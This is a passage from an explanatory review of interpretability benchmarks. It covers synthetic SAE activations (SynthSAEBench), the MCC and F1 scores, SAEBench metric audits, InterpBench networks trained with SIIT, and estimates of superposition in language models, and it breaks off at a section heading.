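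2. It decides which features fire. Each has its own probability pᵢ, from 0.4 for the most common down to 0.0005 for the rarest. The generator draws a number gᵢ from a normal distribution for each feature, and the feature fires if gᵢ is above the threshold that a normal variable exceeds with probability pᵢ. That threshold is 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest.
3. It draws a strength for each firing feature, averaging 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
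4. It applies a hierarchy. Two thirds of the features sit in 128 family trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. If a parent is inactive, the generator switches off its children.
5. It applies mutual exclusion. When several children of one parent fire, the generator keeps one at random.
6. It multiplies each remaining child's strength by its parent's strength, divided by the parent's average.

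The features have no meaning, but naming them makes the last steps easier to follow. Suppose "animal" fires with a strength of 6, against an average of 5, and its children "dog" and "bird" both fire with a strength of 4. Because "animal" is active, one of its children can stay active, but not both. If the generator keeps "dog", it scales the strength of "dog" to 4 × 6/5 = 4.8, and the vector contains 6 times the "animal" direction plus 4.8 times the "dog" direction.

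Steps 4 and 5 would make child features rarer than intended, so the generator raises their probabilities in advance. If "animal" should fire on 20% of vectors and "dog" on 4%, it draws "dog" with 20% probability, because only a fifth of those draws will coincide with an active "animal". A second correction compensates for draws lost to siblings.

The numbers gᵢ in step 2 also make features fire together. Each gᵢ combines 25 random numbers shared by all features, in proportions that differ from feature to feature, with one random number specific to that feature. Two features that each fire on 10% of vectors would fire together on 1% of vectors if they were independent, and on about 3.2% if their gᵢ had a correlation of 0.5. In the standard setting, a typical correlation is only about 0.05, and the two features would fire together on roughly 1.2% of vectors. Most of the dependence between features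 therefore comes from the family trees.

On average 34 features are active at once.

### Two scores

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE trained on it. They then compare the SAE with the ground truth in two ways.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has learned the right directions. An algorithm pairs each SAE direction wⱼ with a different true direction dᵢ so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

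MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ|

A perfect SAE scores 1. An SAE with random directions would score about 0.15 rather than 0, because every direction is about that close to some feature.

F1 measures whether the SAE's features fire at the right times. It treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, recall is the share of the true feature's firings that it catches, and

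F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a true feature is active on 100 vectors and its detector fires on 120, of which 90 are correct. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. An SAE can do well on one score and badly on the other, for example if its directions are right but its features fire too readily.

### Good detectors, but not as good as labelled ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features:

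- A standard SAE pays a penalty for the total strength of its active features.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and ignores anything below it.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of vectors, so one vector can use more features than another. (The older TopK keeps a fixed number for every vector.)
- Matryoshka SAEs, here a variant of BatchTopK, must also reconstruct the vector from their first 128 features alone, from their first 512 and from their first 2,048. This pushes common, general features to the front.
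- Matching pursuit picks features one at a time. It takes the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts that part, and looks for the best fit to what is left.

The team trained each design to use between 15 and 45 features per vector on average, with five random starts per setting. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures of recovery, MCC and F1, even though they reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors best but scored badly on both measures.

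No SAE design detected features very reliably, with the best F1 at about 0.88. The team also trained a logistic regression classifier on ground-truth labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.974. They had a large advantage because SAEs get no labels, and the team also tuned each classifier's threshold for F1. The gap still shows that the vectors contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features and that the SAEs fail to extract some of it.

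Part of the failure may come from the SAE's size, because an SAE with a quarter of the directions it needs can lower its reconstruction error by learning mixtures of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond that SAEs for language models also have too few directions, so handling the shortage is part of the task.

### Reconstruction improves while recovery gets worse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap between features by keeping all 16,384 features and reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. As overlap increased, four of the designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell.

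When feature directions overlap, an SAE can reconstruct a vector from the wrong features. Suppose the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both active with strength 1, so the vector is (1, 1), and the SAE has also learned a third direction, (0.71, 0.71). That direction fits the vector better than either true feature does. Scaled by 1.41, it reproduces the vector exactly, so the SAE can use it instead of the two features that were actually active.

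Such accidental fits become much more common when many directions are packed into few dimensions. A rough calculation suggests that if matching pursuit picked 25 of 4,096 random directions unrelated to a given vector, they would explain less than a fifth of the vector in 1,536 dimensions but more than half of it in 256. Matching pursuit can easily exploit these fits because it chooses each direction to match what the previous picks left unexplained.

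A later study shows that crowding harms three of the other designs more. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a generator that leaves out the sixth step and with different limits on the number of active features. The table shows the average MCC from three random starts.

| Design | 1,536 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
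|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

At 768 dimensions, matching pursuit again does worse than Matryoshka SAEs, but at 256 it does much better than every other design in the table. So although its good reconstructions make it seem to have learned more than it has, a more elaborate way of choosing features isn't necessarily a mistake.

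In the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, three of four SAE designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but found few or none of the true features. The space was even more crowded, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, where a feature's closest neighbour has an average cosine similarity of about 0.36. The same rough calculation suggests that 20 directions picked by matching pursuit from 3,200 random ones would explain over three quarters of an unrelated vector, so an SAE that explains two thirds of the variance may have learned very little.

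The failure is still surprising because Korznikov's team had ruled out the usual explanations by making the features independent, with no hierarchy, and giving each SAE the right size. The team also used a generous standard, counting a feature as found if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. In the easier version of the test, every feature fired on one vector in 160, so none was rare. In the harder version, the rates ranged from about one in 16 to one in 300,000, and Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common.

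TopK was the exception in both versions. Korznikov and colleagues think, but didn't test, that its strict limit on every vector gives training fewer ways to settle on a different set of directions. If they are right, the looser limit of BatchTopK, which its designers introduced as an improvement, does harm in very crowded spaces.

### Patterns that also appear in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the realism of their data by pointing to five results that researchers had already seen in language-model SAEs:

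- Matryoshka SAEs score well on feature quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit does the reverse.
- SAE features are worse detectors than classifiers trained with labels.
- Allowing more active features raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The third and fourth would probably appear in almost any data. Classifiers that see the right answers should beat an SAE that doesn't, and an SAE that fires more features will catch more true ones and raise more false alarms. The rankings of the designs are better evidence, since nothing in the arithmetic forces the SAEs with poor reconstructions to recover features best. The rankings were also fairly stable. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead on recovery, and matching pursuit its lead on reconstruction, when the team changed the correlations, the firing rates or the depth of the trees.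 (When strengths varied very widely, the standard SAE had the best MCC, which the team couldn't explain.)

But the rankings depend on choices that nobody can check against a language model. The Matryoshka design favours general features over specific ones, and the generator puts two thirds of its features into family trees. Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that failed on the data of Korznikov's team, which had no trees. The order also changed when Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features, one for each true feature. Standard SAEs then had an MCC of 0.65, Matryoshka 0.58, BatchTopK 0.54 and JumpReLU 0.48. Much of the drop came from features that had stopped firing, which made up about half of the features in the JumpReLU SAEs. With training recipes that prevent this, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs rose to between 0.81 and 0.86.

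Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features a language model has, or how correlated or hierarchical those features are. They worry most about properties of real networks that nobody has thought of modelling.

An SAE improvement developed on synthetic data would be more convincing if it carried over to a language model. Vafaii and colleagues, whose team includes Chanin, report such a case. Their design, BeFOND, starts with a probability that each feature is present and revises these probabilities over several rounds, rather than using an encoder to compute all the strengths in one step. A feature that already accounts for part of the vector makes overlapping features less likely. They compare this to finding wet grass, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass is just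 as wet as before. They prove that an SAE feature that relies on one fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries can't, in general, reproduce this reasoning when directions overlap.

BeFOND also rescales its updates to correct for feature rarity. Plain gradient descent updates a feature only on vectors where it is active, so it would learn the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench about 800 times more slowly than the most common one.

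With 16,384 features, BeFOND reached an MCC of 0.898 and an F1 of 0.970, and its F1 was still 0.952 on the rarest quarter of the features. The overall F1 is close to the labelled classifiers' 0.974, though the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 features. Classifiers limited to one SAE feature were 78.9% accurate with BeFOND and 77.4% accurate with the best older design, and this gap nearly disappeared when they could use five features. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about something can be edited without changing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 against 0.748. The improvement on synthetic data therefore carried over to Gemma, but the large lead became small in detection and moderate in editing. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

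Designers may fit their SAEs too closely to the benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude worked alone to raise SynthSAEBench scores. Claude found a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010, turned it into an encoder and combined it with the Matryoshka design, which added a few percentage points. The post's author suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and planned a tougher test using a set of models with different correlations and firing rates. At the time, nobody had checked whether the gains carried over to language models.

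### Testing the scores themselves

For the audit of SAEBench, Chanin tested three of its scores on SynthSAEBench:

- Sparse probing picks the few SAE features that best predict a labelled property, such as the language of a text, and measures how well a classifier does with those alone.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the SAE features most closely tied to one class, such as a profession. A classifier for that class should get worse, while classifiers for other professions should not.
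- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. It switches off the SAE features tied to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.

In the synthetic version, a property is whether a certain feature is active, or a short logical combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven sparsity levels) and compared their ranking on each score with their ranking on MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Each score has a setting for how many SAE features to use or switch off.

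| Score | Features used | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (single features) | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing comes out best. Its main weakness is that its scores saturate early. With 16 features, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so accuracy can't distinguish good SAEs from better ones.

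TPP at its usual setting of 10 features did not correlate with MCC. As a control, Chanin also ran TPP on rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. No correlation should appear for these features, but it was higher than in the main test (0.42 at the usual setting).

SCR failed more clearly. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features, and at SCR's usual setting it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When SCR switched off 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to score lower. SCR's correlation with MCC at the usual setting also depended on the synthetic model, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the generator.

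That last result also shows the risk of relying on a single synthetic model, since a researcher who had tested SCR on only one might have approved it. Tests on a real language model agree with the synthetic evidence against TPP and SCR. On SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when computed by switching off 500 features, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends dropping both scores.

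### Activations that no network computed

Chanin couldn't test two other SAEBench scores this way because synthetic activations don't come from a model processing text. In automated interpretation, a language model describes an SAE feature from the texts that activate it, and synthetic activations have no such texts. RAVEL changes a feature inside a model and measures the effect on the model's output, but there is no model here to turn the changed activations into output.

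The features in SynthSAEBench have no effects because no later layers use them. In a real network, later layers use some of the information in the activations but not all of it. For example, they may not use the ANDs that Hänni and colleagues showed can be read from networks with random weights. Synthetic activations can't test whether an SAE distinguishes used information from unused information, or show which of its errors matter. A small error in one direction might affect a network much more than a large error in another, but MCC counts every direction equally.

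The random directions are also simpler than those a trained network would learn. Elhage and colleagues' small networks learned feature arrangements that kept interference low, whereas SynthSAEBench places "dog" no closer to "animal" than to any unrelated feature. Each vector is also sampled independently, whereas the activations at neighbouring words in a text depend on one another.

### Features that curve

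SynthSAEBench also assumes that every feature is linear, meaning that it has a single direction and only the strength along that direction varies. Some concepts in language models aren't linear. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie on a circle and years lie on a helix. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations along such curves, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the curves affect what the model does.

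To test how SAEs handle features that are shapes (manifolds) rather than directions, the team built a generator with eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each kind has six variants, and the resulting 48 shapes are placed at random angles in 128 dimensions. Each vector is the sum of one random point from each of four shapes, plus slight noise. The shapes need 126 dimensions in total (a circle needs two, for example, and a line segment one), so they could fit without overlapping. They overlap somewhat because their angles are random, but the test has much less crowding than SynthSAEBench.

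An SAE has only straight directions, but several of them together can represent a shape. For example, two directions span the plane that contains a circle. Bhalla and colleagues say an SAE captures a shape if it uses the same group of directions for every point on the shape, and if that group can reconstruct the shape with no more directions than the number of dimensions the shape needs.

They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The SAEs captured shapes best with around 4 active features. With fewer, they broke shapes into pieces and used the same features for unrelated shapes. With more, many redundant features fired for each point and no small group accounted for the shape, which the team calls dilution.

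SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B were in the diluted condition. They explained about 85% or more of the variance, but reconstructing a single curve took many more features than the curve has dimensions, and individual features covered only parts of it. On the curve for years, some features fired on years with the same last digit, and others responded to the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues also used the synthetic shapes to validate a method for reassembling shapes that SAEs split across several features. It groups SAE features by whether they tend to fire together or exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. On synthetic data, the groups matched the true shapes. On Llama, the method recovered known curves for temperature and colour, and it found a new group of features that seems to track uncertainty in scientific measurements, though there is no ground truth for checking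 that group. The researchers call the method a workaround because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different random initializations share few features. Curvature is another possible explanation, since two SAEs could divide the same curve into different pieces. Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAE designs produced different individual features, but that those features together traced out very similar curves.

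Curved features also complicate scoring. MCC requires one correct direction for each feature, and a circular feature doesn't have one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to SynthSAEBench but expect them to be hard to evaluate. However, SAEs also miss features in SynthSAEBench, where every feature is linear by construction, so curvature may not be the reason they struggle with language models.

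## How closely these networks resemble naturally trained ones

InterpBench's semi-synthetic networks come close to naturally trained ones in their weights and in how they respond when researchers remove parts of them. But the natural networks in these comparisons are as small as the synthetic ones and perform the same single task, so the evidence doesn't extend to language models. Superposition is harder to compare because nobody knows how much of it a language model has. Designers of synthetic activations have had to choose their own target for the amount of superposition, and SynthSAEBench's target constrains the data very little.

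### Weights

Gupta and colleagues compared four networks that compute frac_prevs, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x": the compiled Tracr network, one trained with SIIT, one trained with IIT alone, and a natural one trained only to give the right answers. They plotted a histogram of each network's weights in the output matrix of the first MLP layer. The SIIT and IIT histograms closely resemble the natural network's, while the Tracr histogram looks very different.

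They put a number on the differences with the KL divergence. If a share pᵢ of one network's weights falls in bin i of the histogram, and a share qᵢ of the other's, then

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 for identical histograms. A network that splits its weights 50/50 between two bins has a divergence of 0.51 from one that splits them 90/10.

| Networks compared | KL divergence |
|---|---|
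| Natural and Tracr | 6.87 |
| Natural and SIIT | 0.16 |
| Natural and IIT | 0.12 |
| SIIT and IIT | 0.04 |
| Tracr and SIIT | 9.83 |

Both kinds of trained network are far closer to the natural one than the Tracr network is. The exact Tracr figures are less informative because they depend on how wide the bins are. The divergence grows without limit when one network has weights in bins that are almost empty for the other.

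These numbers describe one matrix and one task. A histogram also doesn't show where in the matrix each weight sits, so shuffling the weights would ruin the network but leave the histogram unchanged. The comparison shows that SIIT avoids the most obvious flaw of compiled networks, their many zero weights, but it doesn't show that SIIT arranges its weights as ordinary training would.

### Response to ablation

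The second comparison uses ACDC, the circuit discovery method that discards connections with little effect on the output. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that if a synthetic network is realistic, cutting away what ACDC rejects should damage it in much the same way as a natural network. The test has three steps:

1. Run ACDC on the Tracr, SIIT and natural networks for a task, at a range of thresholds. A higher threshold makes ACDC reject more.
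2. At each threshold, replace the activation of every rejected node with its average and measure the network's accuracy.
3. Correlate the accuracies of two networks across the thresholds.

Across 11 randomly chosen tasks, the SIIT networks consistently correlated better with the natural networks than the Tracr networks did. In a finer comparison, the correlation with natural networks averaged 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr over five tasks.

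The gap between those two correlations is more informative than the 0.80 itself. Almost any network loses accuracy as ACDC removes more of it, so some correlation is expected, and even the Tracr networks reach 0.57. Correlation also ignores the level of accuracy. If one network scores 100%, 90% and 50% at three thresholds and another scores 60%, 55% and 35%, their scores correlate perfectly, though the second is much less accurate at the first two thresholds. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by also comparing average accuracy across thresholds on the 16 main tasks, where the SIIT and natural networks were again the most alike.

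Networks trained with IIT alone correlated with the natural ones at 0.86, slightly better than the SIIT networks, even though nodes outside the official circuit often affect their output, a defect SIIT was designed to remove. Gupta and colleagues suggest that IIT networks look more natural because training leaves more of their nodes unconstrained, though they consider the difference too small to support firm claims. If the difference is real, SIIT makes networks slightly less realistic in exchange for a more accurate ground-truth circuit. Otherwise, the test can't distinguish networks that keep their computation inside the circuit from networks that don't, which is a serious limitation for a circuit-discovery benchmark.

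The networks in these tests also differ from the ones in the released benchmark. Gupta and colleagues gave the SIIT and natural networks the same architecture as the Tracr network to keep the number of connections equal, whereas the released networks have up to four attention heads per layer and different widths. The evidence therefore supports SIIT as a training method more directly than it supports the released networks.

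### What "natural" means here

A natural network in these tests is a small transformer trained on the same task as its synthetic counterpart. The natural version of frac_prevs only computes the fraction of "x". In a language model, thousands of other tasks use the same heads and neurons, and a researcher has to find the circuit among them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their networks realistic for their size but very limited in what they do.

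Gupta and colleagues found that, for indirect object identification, nodes inside the circuit had far smaller effects in GPT-2 small than in the InterpBench network. They think GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. The gap may also come partly from InterpBench giving each step of its circuit a whole layer.

The SIIT networks also had very small gradients (how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly), which neither test of realism would reveal. This may be because training continued until the networks passed every swap. Small gradients could put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage.

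The tests also do not establish that a natural network uses the same algorithm as the program. Transformers trained to sort, for example, learned a method that needs one layer, while the RASP program needs two. Two networks with different algorithms could lose accuracy at similar thresholds.

### How much superposition a language model has

InterpBench's networks have too few features to show superposition, so how much superposition is realistic is mainly a question for synthetic activations. Bereska and colleagues tried to measure the amount in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They estimated ψ, their measure of the effective number of features per dimension, from the activity of SAEs taken from earlier work, which had 32,768 features for each part of each layer. They ran the model on 20,000 texts, by which point the estimates had levelled off.

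The highest count was in MLP 1, the second of six layers (numbering starts at 0), but the paper gives two different effective numbers of features for it. The text gives 5,600, with 21,000 SAE features active at least sometimes. A figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. The layer's output is 512 numbers wide, so ψ is about 11 if the effective number is 5,600 and about 20 if it is 10,000. The text elsewhere also gives a factor of 20, and the paper doesn't explain the 5,600.

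Both values are far above 1, which the compressed Tracr networks never exceeded. The counts were highest in MLP layers and lowest in attention layers. With depth, they rose, fell, and rose again before a final drop. The size of the SAE caps ψ, which is one reason ψ is not a literal count of features. With 32,768 features and 512 dimensions, ψ could not have exceeded 64, whatever the model contains.

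SynthSAEBench has about 21 features per dimension. Its ψ would be lower, because ψ gives rare features less weight. This puts the benchmark in roughly the same range as Pythia-70M, but Pythia-70M is a very small model, and the benchmark was designed with a different model in mind.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examined the directions that represent features in four families of open language models. It found strong superposition in all of them, meaning that the models represent nearly all features, with some overlap, and not just the most important ones. The average squared overlap shrank in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions. Random directions behave the same way, since the squared cosine between two of them averages exactly 1/D. This offers some support for generators that draw their directions at random. It doesn't help with counting features,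 because the average overlap between two random directions doesn't depend on how many there are.

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, in dozens of open models. Guha took the average similarity plus two standard deviations as the overlap that a model tolerates between unrelated tokens. The models fell into two groups. In the first, this figure was below 0.1 and the embeddings were nearly perpendicular. In the second, it was above 0.2 and the average similarity was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so the embeddings mostly pointed in related directions. Nearly all the models in the second group use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Guha hypothesizes that features obey the same limits as embeddings in the first group. If the second group's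 features were arranged like its embeddings, nearly perpendicular random directions would imitate them poorly.

A third line of work concerns how many features a model could hold. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that when only a few features are active at a time, the number that a linear readout can recover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is a limit on capacity and doesn't show how many features a model actually uses. Researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but an SAE's designer chooses the maximum number of features, so the count may not match the number the model uses.

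### Superposition without training

Some of what SAEs find in a language model may not come from training at all. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- the model as it was before any training
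- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings
- a control in which each token gets a new random vector every time it appears, so that the input carries no consistent information

A version of Llama 3.1 70B scored the SAEs by writing a description of each feature and then judging, from the description alone, whether someone had correctly marked the words that activate it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were also similar for the trained and random networks, and often much lower for the control. In the smallest models, the random networks' descriptions scored noticeably worse than the trained networks'.

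The features themselves differed between trained and random models. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe but requires no understanding of the text. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models.

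They offer two possible explanations for the similar scores, with small experiments in support of each. The first is that the superposition is already in the language and passes through the network unharmed. Suppose an input vector is a sum of feature directions:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Multiplying it by any matrix W, trained or random, gives

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + f₃(Wd₃) + …

The same features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. Training an SAE on the output of this kind of random layer is therefore much the same problem as training one on its input.

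The second explanation is that random networks create or strengthen such structure. Heap and colleagues generated vectors from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and random noise with the same average and spread. SAEs could describe the vectors much more sparsely than the noise. After both passed through an untrained MLP, the gap nearly closed, which suggests that such an MLP produces fairly sparse outputs from almost any input. Ordinary word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through an untrained MLP. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in a transformer.

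Either explanation makes the target for synthetic data less clear. Bereska and colleagues give no value of ψ for an untrained Pythia-70M, so it is uncertain how much of the 11 or 20 comes from training. The case for SynthSAEBench has a similar gap. SynthSAEBench cites five patterns that its data share with SAEs on language models. If SAEs on a random transformer showed the same patterns, they would be evidence only that the data resemble text passed through any network, trained or not.

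The scores can detect an SAE that has learned nothing, even if they can't always do the same for a transformer. When Chanin replaced a standard SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one that had random directions and the same number of active features, all six of the scores he tested fell well below those of the real SAE. But the gap can be small. The random SAE still scored 0.74 on sparse probing, which a careless reader could take for the score of a weak but working SAE. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs came within 3 to 8% of ordinary ones when a classifier could use five features.

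### A billion features in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the level of superposition in SynthSAEBench by how close each feature is to its nearest neighbour. For every feature, they take the largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, and then average over all N features:

ρ = average over i of the largest |dᵢ · dⱼ|, with j ≠ i

If all the features are perpendicular, ρ is 0. In SynthSAEBench, ρ is about 0.15. The paper estimates that a billion features would produce a similar value in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

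A short calculation shows how much this match depends on the billion. The cosine between two random directions in D dimensions is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. The largest of N such values, ignoring signs, is about √(2 ln(2N)) standard deviations from zero, so

ρ ≈ √(2 ln(2N) / D)

For SynthSAEBench, N is 16,384 and D is 768. Then ln(2N) is 10.4 and ρ comes out at 0.165, slightly above the true value of 0.15 because the formula overestimates a little. For a billion features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, ln(2N) is 21.4 and ρ is 0.136. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also print a simpler approximation, √(ln N / D), which gives only 0.11 for their own benchmark. Their figure of 0.15 agrees with the exact distribution, so the slip doesn't affect it.)

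| Features | Dimensions | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.165 |
| 16,384 | 2,304 | 0.095 |
| 1 million | 2,304 | 0.112 |
| 1 billion | 2,304 | 0.136 |
| 1 trillion | 2,304 | 0.157 |

The two values of ρ are similar, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say, but almost any number of features would have given a similar value. Multiplying the number of features by a thousand adds only about 0.02 to ρ. The number of dimensions affects ρ far more, which is why 16,384 features can give a similar value to a billion features in a space three times as wide.

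Running the formula backwards shows that small changes in ρ imply very large changes in the number of features. In 2,304 dimensions, a ρ of 0.14 corresponds to about 3 billion features, 0.15 to 90 billion and 0.16 to 3 trillion. Guha found the same extreme sensitivity in his estimates of capacity. Gemma would need about 18 trillion features to match SynthSAEBench exactly under this formula. Nobody could measure the overlaps in a real model precisely enough to choose between these numbers, even if they knew which directions to measure.

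Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their figure of a billion features in Gemma only a reasonable baseline, and don't claim to have measured it. They also point out that wider models should have less overlap. Even with 10 trillion features, ρ falls below 0.1 at around 6,000 dimensions. By this measure, SynthSAEBench is harder than a large modern model would be, if that model's features point in random directions.

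### The number of active features

The nearest neighbour of a feature causes interference only when it is active, and on most inputs it isn't. What disturbs a reading is the combined overlap with all the features that are active at that moment. Suppose k features are active with strength 1, and a researcher measures the activation vector along the direction of some other feature. The correct reading is 0, but the actual reading is the sum of k cosines. Each has a variance of 1/D, so the typical size of the sum is

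interference ≈ √(k / D)

In SynthSAEBench, 34 features are active on average, and the interference is √(34/768), or about 0.21. A real feature of strength 1 would therefore give a reading of 1, plus or minus 0.21. The same calculation for Gemma requires a value of k, which nobody knows:

| Active features in 2,304 dimensions | Interference |
|---|---|
| 34 | 0.12 |
| 102 | 0.21 |
| 125 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.47 |

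The value of 125 comes from the Gemma SAE that Chanin used, which averages 124.7 active features. If that were the true number of active features, SynthSAEBench would have about the right interference. But the training settings of an SAE largely determine how many of its features are active, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

This formula doesn't include N, the total number of features, and the formula for ρ doesn't include k, so a generator can match a real model on one measure and miss badly on the other. A model with Gemma's width, a billion features and 34 of them active would have nearly the same ρ as SynthSAEBench but little more than half its interference. With 500 active, ρ would be the same but the interference would be more than twice SynthSAEBench's.

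In theoretical work, k is also the more important number. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as k² to work for every possible combination of active features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the vector can succeed with a width that grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. The value of k in the synthetic data could therefore affect which SAE designs do well.

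The total number of features does affect the number of false alarms. Suppose a simple detector reports a feature whenever its reading exceeds 0.5. In SynthSAEBench, interference alone would push about 140 inactive features above 0.5 on a typical vector. In Gemma, with a billion features and 125 active, it would push about 16 million above 0.5, although the interference in each reading is almost the same. A trained SAE is a less crude detector and looks for far fewer features, but a benchmark with 16,384 features can't show how a method performs when there are a billion it could wrongly report.

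Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their vectors an average length of 28, matching those in layer 10 of Pythia-160M, a model that also has 768 dimensions. This length depends on k, the number of active features, but doesn't determine it, because k nearly perpendicular features of strength c add up to a vector of length about c√k. For example, 34 features of strength 4.8 and 100 features of strength 2.8 both give 28. When the researchers tested their rankings of SAE designs at other firing rates, they tried only lower ones, though a language model might well have more active features than the benchmark.

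## How certain the known circuit remains

The known circuit becomes less certain as a test network more closely resembles a natural one. In a Tracr network, a program determines every weight, so the builders can list every component, connection and direction that the computation uses. For other test networks, the list is shorter or less certain.

| Network | How researchers know the circuit | What stays uncertain |
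|---|---|---|
| Compiled | A program determined every weight | Very little |
| Compressed | The same program, squeezed into fewer dimensions | Whether each variable kept its encoding |
| Trained with SIIT | Swapping parts has the effects that the program predicts | How each part works inside, and what happens on unusual inputs |
| Weight-sparse | Researchers read it off a trained network with few connections | Whether the full network really uses it |
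| Natural | Researchers pieced it together by experiment | Whether it is complete, and whether it is the only one |

### What a perfect swap score leaves open

Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed every swap tested in validation. This is good evidence that the circuit's parts carry the right information, but they tested only a sample of the possible swaps. Even their smallest validation set, with 4,000 inputs, contains 16 million ordered pairs.

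A perfect score also applies only to inputs like those used in training. For example, a network might compute 3x + 2 as A + B + C, where A = 3x is the circuit and B and C should both stay at 1. If x never exceeded 10 in training, B could equal 1 + ReLU(x − 10) and no swap would reveal it. At x = 12, B is 3 and the network outputs 40 instead of 38.

The score also applies only to whole attention heads and MLP layers, so when Gupta and colleagues evaluate a discovery method, they count a head as found even if the method returned only the part that decides where the head attends. Khan and colleagues label what each component does by tracing it back to the RASP variable it stands for. A perfect swap score supports the claim that the component carries this variable, but not that it computes or encodes the variable as the program does.

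Some errors are more mundane. Tan and colleagues found that one of the released InterpBench networks was defective.

### Ablating what should not matter

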